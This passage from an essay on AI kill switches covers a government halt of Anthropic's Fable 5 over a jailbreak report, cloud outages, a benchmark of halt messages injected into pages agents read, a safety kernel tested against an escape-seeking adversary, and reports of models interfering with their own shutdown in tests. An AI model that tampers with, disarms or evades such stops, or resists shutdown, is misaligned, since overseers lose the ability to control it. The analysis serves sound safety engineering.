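The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the result a "global kill switch" and notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

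The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. Both trace the order to a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says Amazon researchers wrote the report. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

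Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." The company says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When it repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could do the same.

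The order was a spurious trip if Anthropic is right. Even if Sacks is right that there was a real danger, it's hard to see why the halt had to be so wide. Anthropic is hardly neutral, but the way the dispute ended suggests that the fault was narrow. The government lifted the controls after the company trained a classifier, a small automated filter, that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but that is a much smaller harm than losing the model.

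The halt widened twice. The report concerned one technique, but the order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and the shutdown then covered everyone.

The law probably caused the first widening. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the order's coverage of foreign nationals was most likely a side effect of the only legal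 tool immediately available.

The second widening was technical, because the order named a group that the platform could not separate from its other users. Anthropic could in theory have collected proof of nationality from all its users, but it would have had to hold identity documents for a very large number of people in case such an order arrived. Officials would do better to write orders in terms that platforms already record, such as an account, a model version or a pattern of use.

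An operator can also see what a halt will stop before confirming it. On the example platform, the console could check the order against the inventory and show that fourteen agents will stop, including one that books blood deliveries. This would take a few seconds. An official could ask for the same kind of list before signing a halt order to an AI company.

The government meant its shutdown order to prevent cyberattacks, but the think tank CEPA points out that it hurt the people who defend against them. The order may also have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they needed to repair. If a customer such as the hospital supplier had been running its agents on Fable 5, it would have lost the model on a Friday evening with no notice.

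The case also illustrates the risk of abuse, although nobody has shown that abuse occurred. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order set no standard for when such a halt is justified, so outsiders can't easily tell caution from retaliation. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies every time a vulnerability surfaces. The possibility of a halt can also put pressure on a company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Anthropic promised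 afterwards to give the government earlier access to its new models.

Anthropic still wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress must set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Many people who call a central halt a hazard may object only to a halt without rules.

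### Three outages

Rules would not prevent accidents. Each of the following outages began with an ordinary change to a system that reached a large part of a company's machines, and none involved a rogue AI.

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of 5 December 2025, its engineers were increasing how much of each request their firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed software flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers disabled its rules with a killswitch, a command for quickly turning off a misbehaving firewall rule.

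The operators had used the killswitch several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, but a later step looked for the results the rule would have produced, found nothing, and failed with an error. The bug had been there for many years, and no earlier use of the killswitch had triggered it.

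The command spread through Cloudflare's network within seconds. Websites that used an older version of its software and a particular set of firewall rules returned errors for nearly every request. These sites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, were down for about 25 minutes. The engineers had meant to stop one internal tool that had no effect on customers, so even a narrow halt can do wide damage if the code that carries it out is faulty.

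The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a central service that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). In May, engineers added a check to Service Control and released it region by region, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, so the release never tested it. On 12 June a policy of that kind arrived with some fields blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

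Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new check had a "red button" for turning it off, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Most regions then recovered, but in the large us-central1 region all the restarting programs called the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, reported in its *Incident Review* (2025) that its own services were disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, the main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. Customers had trouble finding out what was happening because Google's status page was also down and some of them ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud.

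OpenAI had a longer outage on 11 December 2024, and how it unfolded is more worrying for anyone designing a stop. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes the outage to a new telemetry service, installed to collect measurements from the company's clusters of machines. The service caused thousands of machines to send demanding requests to the control plane at once, and the control plane failed in most of the large clusters. The machines running the models could mostly work without it, but they needed it to look up one another's network addresses. Stored copies of the addresses hid the problem for about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued.

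By 3:16 pm, when customers first noticed the problem, the engineers already knew the cause. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but could only do so through the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They shrank the clusters, blocked some requests and added more control-plane servers until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after the trouble began, and the outage had affected all of OpenAI's services. A halt order sent through the same control plane that afternoon would probably have failed to get through too.

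Shared interlocks carry a similar risk. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a change to the settings of a safety filter that serves all the Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour 58 minutes. If a company puts one filter in front of every model, that filter can stop them all, just as a kill switch can.

These outages are good evidence against sending any change to every machine at once without a trial, but weaker evidence against kill switches, since only Cloudflare's outage began with one. Google's red button helped end its outage, and OpenAI's outage went on for hours because engineers could not stop a program they had already identified.

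### Comparing false halts with emergencies

Whether a central stop is worth its risks depends on how often it will be triggered by mistake and how often a real emergency will occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a stop for the whole of a large platform halts it by mistake once every two years, at a cost of $5 million each time, or $2.5 million a year on average. Suppose also that an emergency would cost $500 million, and that the stop prevents the loss 90% of the time. It then saves an average of $450 million per emergency, and the yearly saving is that sum divided by the average number of years between emergencies.

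| Average time between emergencies | Saved per year | Lost to false halts per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $9 million | $2.5 million | Gain of $6.5 million |
| 180 years | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | None |
| 500 years | $0.9 million | $2.5 million | Loss of $1.6 million |

A supporter and an opponent of the stop could therefore agree on every figure except the frequency of emergencies and reach opposite conclusions. Experience won't settle that disagreement soon, because a company will probably see no emergencies in its first five years whether they come once in 50 years on average or once in 500. The chance of seeing none is about 90% in the first case and about 99% in the second.

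The risk of theft somewhat weakens the case for the stop. An intruder would choose the most damaging moment, so a malicious halt should cost more than an accidental one. If a malicious halt happened once a century and cost $100 million, it would add $1 million a year to the stop's expected cost. The stop would then pay for itself only if emergencies came more often than about once in 130 years.

Narrowing the scope of a halt has a bigger effect in the other direction. If most halts stopped only the agents that spend money, a false one might cost $500,000 instead of $5 million, which would average $250,000 a year. The smaller halt would miss some emergencies, but even if it prevented the loss only 60% of the time, it would be worth having for an emergency that came once in 1,200 years.

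Comparing average costs ignores how large a loss a company can survive and who bears the harm. A company that could not survive a $500 million loss might reasonably pay $1.6 million a year to avoid most of the risk, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. If a model's supplier halts it by mistake or fails to stop an emergency, hospitals and their patients bear much of the harm, and the supplier may never count it. A company that counts only its own losses could therefore overestimate or underestimate the value of a halt.

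### Graduated measures, backups and staged delivery

Supporters of central stops reply that they want stops that can vary in scope. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, point out that a halt can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and that broader action does more collateral damage. They propose that whoever issues an order first identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive intervention that would stop it, who controls that intervention, and how to verify the result. Blocking one network address or account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

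This reply seems the best, and the cost comparison supports it. Its weakness is that a narrow halt requires information, which may be scarce in the first minutes of an incident, as it was at noon on the day of the glove order.

Backup systems reduce the harm when a halt stops more than it needs to. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a halt could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. The hospital supplier could keep an older forecasting model ready, arrange access to a second company's model for its agents, and let staff place urgent orders by telephone. In June, a customer could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, but not if the order had covered the whole company. A backup that nobody has used for a year may not work, so the supplier might run one warehouse on it for a day each month.

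Staged delivery would address the kind of accident Cloudflare had. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published two weeks after the December outage, extends the staged rollouts it already used for new software to settings changes. Cloudflare found that near-instant delivery is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary."

A halt may be one of the cases where an order has to go everywhere at once. In December, Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident about three minutes after a faulty change went out, by which time the change had reached the whole network. A staged rollout that waited three minutes for those alerts would have avoided most of the damage, but staging a halt the same way would give a misbehaving agent three more minutes. One compromise is to rehearse the common halt orders on every type of machine and every type of work they might stop, and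 let only those orders go everywhere at once. An unrehearsed order would go to one machine of each type first. Rehearsals on every type of rule would probably have exposed Cloudflare's bug years earlier.

None of these replies removes the disagreement between the three views, which comes down to four questions:

- **Reach.** Can a halt get to every copy, credential and queued order that it needs to stop, and leave everything else running?
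- **Independence.** Can the system being stopped, or an intruder, interfere with the stop, and can one fault disable several protections together?
- **Default behaviour.** What should each part of the platform do when it can no longer receive a halt signal?
- **Speed.** How long does it take to get from the first warning to a full stop, and how much harm can an agent do in that time?

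## Can the stop be kept out of reach of what it stops?

Like an employee with a computer, an agent can edit files, install software and use passwords. If it can use those abilities on the program that halts it, that program works only as long as the agent doesn't interfere with it. Computer-security engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when people who didn't trust one another began to share computers.

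### The gatekeeper test

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time. Anybody who could write programs for that machine could try to take over its operating system, and with it everybody else's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a gatekeeper called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

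- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these conditions to explain why a Honeywell system of the time was unsafe. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of the memory, but lifted that restriction whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the gatekeeper, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for anyone to check completely.

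The ban on tampering with a kill switch covers the program that carries out the halt, the list of halts in force, the keys used to sign halt orders and the channel that delivers them.

It is harder to meet the condition that every attempt goes through the gatekeeper, because a kill switch may sit idle for months. One solution is for the enforcement points to check for current halts before every action. The switch is then always in use, and a halt only changes the result of the check from allow to deny. This works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. If the ordering agent must reach suppliers through the tool gateway but can log in to the bank directly, the gateway can't stop its payments.

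A central stop with an inventory, a console and lineage queries is too large to verify completely, but most of it doesn't need to be. The critical part is the short piece of code that checks whether an agent is under a halt and blocks the action if it is. A fault in the console could still prevent the duty officer from issuing a halt order, so the officer needs a second, simpler way to send one.

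Anderson's reference monitor depends on the operator to identify every user correctly, secure the machines and communications, and buy hardware that works. Anderson also thought there was little chance of making a system secure later if its designers hadn't planned for security from the start. For example, if the hospital supplier gave its agents direct logins for a year and then added a gateway, it would have to find and replace every login.

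### Five places for the switch

The table shows what has to go wrong before a halt fails, depending on where the engineers put the switch.

| Where the switch is | What must fail for the halt to fail |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | The model does not read the instruction, or does not follow it |
| A check inside the agent's process | Something in the same process alters the check, or a developer forgot to attach it to one of the tools |
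| A separate process on the same machine | The operating system stops keeping the two programs apart, the agent gains administrator rights, or the machine freezes |
| A separate service that controls credentials and network access | The agent has a credential or a route that the service does not control, or gains rights over the service itself |
| Hardware or power | A relay sticks, backup power takes over, or a copy is running somewhere else |

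The stops in the lower rows are generally harder for an adversary to defeat, but they are also cruder. An instruction can let the ordering agent finish its current order before stopping, while a power switch would also cut off everything else on the machine.

### Telling the agent to stop

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) measured how often an instruction alone is enough to stop an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, assumes that the person trying to stop the agent can reach it only through what it reads. The glove supplier, for example, can't log in to the hospital company's servers, but it could put a halt message on its own ordering page.

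The benchmark has 550 prompts that tell a web-browsing agent to do something harmful, such as collect personal data or scan a site for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues placed a message in the second page each agent opened. They counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it met the message, before doing anything harmful. Their main score excludes runs where the model had already refused the task on its own.

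They compared four messages: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters produced by an optimisation program, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard was the best of 100 candidates that an algorithm had tried, looking for a message that would lead the model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

| Message | Harmful runs halted (average of 13 combinations of model and set-up) | Legitimate tasks still completed (GPT-5.2 only; 78.7% with no message) |
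|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest single success rate was 98.11%, for AutoGuard on a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images of the page. But the average across all four messages ranged from 46.2% for GPT-5.2 to 8.9% for Gemma 4. When the researchers set up agents in advance to ignore halt messages, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16.4%.

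The legal notice tended to work on models that were already more likely to refuse the tasks. It halted 73% of runs with the standard GPT-5.2 agent, which refused many of the tasks even without the notice, but only 0.16% of runs with a model stripped of its safety training. The pattern doesn't hold for every message, since AutoGuard and the direct command still halted the stripped model in more than a third of runs.

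The results in the right-hand column are as discouraging as those in the middle one. A supplier that put AutoGuard on its ordering page would turn away most agents sent by its honest customers too. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of their messages is ready to use as a selective kill switch.

Their figures are also upper limits, because they made sure the agent received the message, and a real agent might never open the page that contains it. They ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and recorded whether the agent halted but not whether it had done harm. The models they tested are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which could respond differently.

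A company that controls its own agents has better options than telling them to stop, but an instruction is still a good way to begin a controlled stop. If the agent hasn't stopped after, say, a minute, a mechanism that doesn't need its cooperation should take over.

### Moving the switch outside the agent

Several commercial products put the check inside the agent's process. Developers using Galileo Agent Control or Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit attach checks to the agent's steps, and a check raises an error when a policy forbids the action. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) object that the agent's own software has to call the check, so a tool without a check is ungoverned. They also argue that anything that can change the agent's process can change a check inside it. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which built an alternative. They concede that the commercial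 products allow much richer policies and a closer view of each step.

Moving the check to a separate process on the same machine removes both weaknesses if the agent's actions can reach the outside world only through that process. The operating system prevents one program from writing to another's memory, which is enough to contain most accidents. But an agent with administrator rights can override that barrier, and agents that install software or manage servers often need those rights.

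A service on other machines avoids this dependence. In a case study of the agent software OpenClaw, Bengio and colleagues report, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a control plane that is separate from the agent and protected from tampering by it. This control plane should probably also be separate from the platform's ordinary one, which may be overloaded when the operator needs it, as OpenAI's was in December 2024.

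For the hospital supplier, the tool gateway and the credential service are the best places for the main switch, because nearly everything harmful the ordering agent can do requires a login somewhere. They would be less useful against a model whose computation is itself the danger, such as one designing an attack offline. In that case, the operator would have to stop the process or cut the power. It makes sense to have all three, as long as they don't all depend on the same login system.

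### The safety kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel is a detailed attempt to meet Anderson's conditions for AI agents. It is a separate program that approves or refuses each consequential action. A request passes checkpoints at the web server, in the application, at the individual tool, and in the software that contacts the kernel, and any of the four can refuse it. The software won't build if a developer leaves out a checkpoint, and a background program looks for actions that skipped one. The agent cannot start unless it can reach the kernel.

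The design also accounts for failure of the kernel itself. Every approved action adds an entry to a log, which must be signed with a key that the operator holds and the kernel does not. An intruder who took over the kernel could approve forbidden actions but could not produce a log that would pass an outside inspection.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on an exact replica of their production system, an AI system that modifies its own components. An adversary program built to escape made 1,000 attempts to change the system. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts on the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it blocked all 300 further attempts, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate series of 6,240 requests, many with forged or reused approvals, none bypassed the kernel.

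Dobrin and Chmiel backed this up with a mathematical proof about one function, which decides whether a request may go ahead after the kernel has been failing to respond. The function has only twelve possible input combinations, so a checking tool could cover them all. It is small in the way Anderson wanted. The code that verifies signatures, keeps the log and applies the policies is larger, and Dobrin and Chmiel have tested it but not proved it correct.

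They state several other limits. Their failure to find a bypass is evidence only about the kinds of attack they tried, and no outside team has attacked a live installation. They assumed that the machine the agent runs on can be trusted, and that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that stores the policies. A person who misuses that key can approve a malicious policy alone, because approval by several people exists only as a prototype. They also checked the kernel's decisions but not whether the changes it allowed took lasting effect.

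Anderson would have put little weight on the number of refusals. According to his Air Force study, when a "tiger team" of experts tests a system by trying to break into it and fails, the system's security remains unknown, because a better team might have succeeded. At the time, no known tiger team had failed. The design is better evidence than the number of refusals, because anybody can examine which routes exist and who holds which key.

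### How rockets do it

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that strays from its safe path, before it can endanger people on the ground. The system can't rely on the rocket's guidance system, because a guidance failure may be the reason the rocket has to be destroyed. Engineers traditionally give it its own batteries, wiring and explosive charges, with duplicates of the important parts. In newer, autonomous systems, the computer that decides whether to destroy the rocket is also on board. A stop can therefore be very close to the thing it stops, as long as it doesn't depend on that thing to work.

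The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The part on the rocket and any part on the ground must each meet that figure. If both parts only just meet it, the system needs both to work, and their failures are independent, the whole system has a reliability of 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, which means it would fail about once in 500 uses.

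Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 2,995 consecutive successes, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. The regulation therefore accepts a combination of design, analysis and testing. By the same formula, the safety kernel's 300 refusals under the kill switch would support a reliability of only about 99%. Even that assumes that failures occur at random, whereas an adversary keeps looking for a request that gets through.

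Not every rocket has to meet this standard. According to a 2025 Federal Register notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an operator that relies on flight termination needs a highly reliable system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in uncontrolled areas. If the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. An AI company could similarly set the strictest standard for switches on agents that can move money or affect patients, and a looser one for the switch on a forecasting model under test.

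An operator also has to account for everything the halt depends on. An earlier set of US rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, applied the 0.999 figure to the whole command system on the ground, including the switches, software, transmitters, power supply and air conditioning. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required an analysis of single points of failure. The hospital supplier's list would include the duty officer's telephone, the console's login page and the network link to the gateway. Current rules also require operators to keep radio interference from impairing the system. The nearest equivalent on an AI platform is heavy traffic, so halt orders need network capacity that the agents can't use up.

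SpaceX's Starship lost steering about 85 seconds into its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, and later began to tumble. The termination command went out, but the charges did not break up the propellant tanks quickly enough. Elon Musk said about 40 seconds passed between the command and the vehicle's break-up (Foust, *Starship after the dust settles*), which he called "way too long" (MyRGV, 2023). Fortune (2023) puts the delay at nearly a minute. Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord, particularly for high altitudes. The FAA (2023) closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

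Better separation would not have helped, because nothing had interfered with the switch. An equivalent failure would occur on the example platform if the credential service revoked the ordering agent's token immediately but the supplier's site kept accepting it for another hour. A test that checked only whether the token had been revoked would miss the problem.

### Rules for building the switch

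The halted system should have no write access to the switch, its code, its logs or its credentials. Otherwise, an agent could disable the switch by changing its code, make a failed halt look successful by changing the logs, or release itself with the credentials. The same rule has to cover the tools that build and update the switch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator accounts on an internal package server, so they could have reached a switch that took its updates from that server. As a further check, Dobrin and Chmiel's design compares the fingerprint of the running kernel with one the operator has signed.

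Stopping should be easy, but disarming the switch should require two people. Disarming includes anything that would keep the switch from working later, such as exempting an agent or removing a checkpoint. People will notice an unnecessary stop within minutes, but they may not notice a disarmed switch until they need it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this two-key idea among its principles of secure design, under the name "separation of privilege". The launch rules similarly forbid people from approving their own work on safety software and require an independent team to test the most critical parts. Stopping the entire platform might need to be harder, since a mistaken halt could interrupt the blood deliveries.

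Enforcement points must recognise genuine orders. A digital signature shows who sent an order but not whether it is new, so with a signature alone, a release order from last month could end today's halt. Each order therefore needs an expiry time and a serial number, and should name the halt it starts or ends. The enforcement points can check signatures with a public key they already store, so they don't have to contact another service during an emergency. The operator should also keep a physical switch that needs no signature, in a locked room, in case the signing system is down.

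A halt on an agent must also cover its child agents and queued jobs. If every permission records the chain of agents that passed it on, the enforcement point can refuse an action whenever any agent in that chain is halted. This doesn't cover separate agents that help one another. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel checks each agent's actions individually, and they leave open what happens when one agent's actions weaken the controls on another.

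Finally, the company should test the whole path on live systems. Once a month, the duty officer could halt a real ordering agent at a quiet hour, then ask the supplier to confirm that the agent's login no longer works. A test program with exactly the agent's permissions should also try to edit the list of halts, and the test should fail if the edit succeeds. The drill needs to include people as well as software. The launch rules require operators to define who may order an abort and to give them direct access to the live safety information they need.

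### Making the model willing to stop

All of these rules assume the agent won't cooperate. The alternative is to build a model that accepts being stopped and corrected, a property researchers call corrigibility. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so developers can't assume a model has this property.

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) therefore explores making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal, an idea that builds on earlier work by other researchers. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do the useful work. One that became unexpectedly powerful would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

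The proposal uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, which is deliberately weak, and an off switch lies just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. They design the inner sandbox so that the AI could use any dangerous ability to reach the switch quickly. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it.

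Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, and is open about how much the proof assumes. Let *c* be any dangerous set of capabilities. The proof needs four things to be true:

- Some lower set of capabilities, *a*, is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Before building an AI with capabilities *c*, developers finish testing one with capabilities *b*, somewhere between *a* and *c*.
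- The AI with capabilities *b* leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four hold, the developers stop at *b* and never reach *c*, but any of them could be false. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner sandbox, or capabilities may jump from below *a* to *c* in one step. Training may produce a model that appears to have the shutdown goal but behaves differently outside its tests. And a company whose model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

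Giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down could also cause harm. The AI might make large changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds, or find a destructive way to bring it about. Society might come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to switch itself off. Conitzer also concedes that one of today's language models, given a straightforward version of this goal, might spend all its time looking for a way to shut itself down, although he expects developers could overcome this.

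For these reasons, Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among several. A shutdown goal would not replace a gateway on the hospital supplier's platform, but the two would fail for different reasons. The gateway fails if the agent gets access that its designers didn't foresee. A shutdown goal might still work against an AI capable enough to get past the gateway, but only if training instilled the goal properly.

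### What "cannot be bypassed" can mean

No kill switch is out of everyone's reach, because someone has to maintain it. Anderson's method is to define the threats a system must be secure against before designing it. Likewise, anyone who claims that a kill switch cannot be bypassed has to specify an adversary and what that adversary can access.

For the ordering agent, the claim might be that once the gateway has applied a halt, the agent cannot place an order or make a payment through it, even if the agent has complete control of its own process, as long as it has no credentials beyond those in the inventory. The claim depends on three conditions that engineers can examine, which are that the gateway is the only route to the suppliers and the bank, that its halt check is correct, and that the operator's keys remain secret. The claim doesn't cover an intruder with administrator rights over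 the gateway, an employee who misuses a key, or a copy of the agent on somebody else's machines.

The claim can also become false without anybody touching the switch. If a manager gives the agent a direct login to the courier's payment page, the gateway is no longer the only route for payments. The credential service should therefore check every new permission against the claim before granting it, and hold back any that would make the claim false until two people approve it.

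## Do separate interlocks fail together?

If the ordering agent finds a way around the gateway's halt check, a payment limit at the bank may still stop it. Engineers call this redundancy. In theory, a second protection can make a failed halt hundreds of times rarer, but the gain is usually much smaller because of common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables both protections.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

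A channel is one complete path that can stop the system, from the sensor that detects a problem to the valve or program that cuts off the work. The most dangerous failures are those that go unnoticed, and so unrepaired, until somebody tests the channel or needs it.

Let λ be the number of silent failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. The channel works just after a test, and the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. Between tests, this chance rises from zero to about λT, so it averages about λT/2. Since an emergency could come at any moment, that average is the channel's probability of failure on demand.

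If either of two channels can stop the system, the halt fails only when both have broken. The probability of this is (λt)² at time t and averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, two of the three channels must agree before the system stops, so the halt fails once any two have broken. There are three possible pairs, each contributing (λT)²/3, so the average probability of failure is (λT)². Lundteigen and Rausand derive these results in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assuming that the channels are identical, fail independently and are tested at the same time.

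The formulas in IEC 61508-6, the part of the industrial safety standard that covers such calculations, also count repair time and the failures that a system detects by itself (*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6*, 2024). For two channels, *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the standard's result as 2λ² multiplied by two average downtimes. Without repair time and detected failures, those downtimes are T/2 and T/3, and the product is again (λT)²/3. The same check works for two-out-of-three voting, where 6λ² replaces 2λ².

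The beta factor, β, corrects for common causes. It is the share of a channel's failures that disable all the channels together. These failures act like one extra channel that everything depends on, so they add βλT/2. Each channel's rate of independent failures falls to (1 − β)λ.

Suppose a channel fails silently 0.00001 times an hour (about once in 11 years), someone tests it every 720 hours (about once a month), and β is 10%.

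| Arrangement | Formula | Chance that the halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.0036 (1 in 280) |
| Two independent channels | (λT)²/3 | 0.000017 (1 in 58,000) |
| Two realistic channels | ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 0.00037 (1 in 2,700) |

The second channel makes the halt slightly less than ten times more reliable. If common causes were ignored, the improvement would appear to be about 200 times. Common causes account for 96% of the remaining risk. A third or fourth identical channel would barely help, because the common-cause term of 0.00036 stays the same however many there are. IEC 61508 grades safety functions in four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. By this calculation, the pair belongs in the second-highest level, but an engineer who ignored common causes would place it in the highest.

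The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Lundteigen writes in *Reliability Analysis* that β is typically 1% to 10% for silent failures, and that engineers often take their value from a checklist. One checklist for machinery gives points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and trained designers, and a score above 85 out of 100 gives a β of 1%.

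Field data suggest that such estimates can be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. With a β of 20%, the second channel in the example would make the halt only about five times more reliable. The figures varied greatly between installations, so they are a poor guide to β on an AI platform. They still give good reason to distrust a low value that nobody has checked against real failures.

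### More frequent tests, and voting

Testing more often shortens the time a silent fault can go unnoticed.

| Time between tests | One channel | Two independent channels | Two channels, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.044 | 0.0026 | 0.0065 |
| One month | 0.0036 | 0.000017 | 0.00037 |
| One week | 0.00084 | 0.0000009 | 0.000085 |
| One day | 0.00012 | 0.00000002 | 0.000012 |

A single channel tested daily is about three times as reliable as a realistic pair tested monthly. Frequent testing of one channel may be the better choice for software, because a program can attempt a forbidden order every night, whereas a chemical plant may have to interrupt production to test a valve. However, a test only finds the faults it exercises. A nightly order for two million gloves would confirm that the spending cap blocks one huge order, but it would not reveal that the cap fails to add up forty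 smaller ones.

Voting addresses the opposite problem, false halts. Suppose each monitor on the ordering agent raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, each alarm lasts eight hours, and 10% of false alarms affect all the monitors at once. The false-halt figures below come from Ye's formulas, and the other column assumes monthly tests, as before.

| Arrangement | Chance that the halt fails | Average time between false halts |
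|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.0036 | 6 weeks |
| Two, and either can halt the agent | 0.00037 | 3 weeks |
| Two, and both must agree | 0.0072 | 1 year |
| Three, and any two must agree | 0.00040 | 10 months |

Three voting monitors are almost as reliable in an emergency as the pair in the second row, and they cause far fewer false halts because two unrelated false alarms seldom overlap. Most of the remaining false halts have a common cause. The 0.00040 may be too low. Lundteigen describes a Norwegian method that doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, since a shared cause can defeat the vote by disabling only two of the three channels. That would raise the figure to nearly 0.0008.

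### Salem, February 1983

The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two trip breakers in series. If either opened, the control rods lost the power that held them up and dropped into the core, which shut the reactor down. In theory this made the shutdown reliable, because only one breaker had to work.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage attachment, a latch that should release when its coil loses power. An operator's manual trip used that attachment and also energised the second device, a shunt trip coil.

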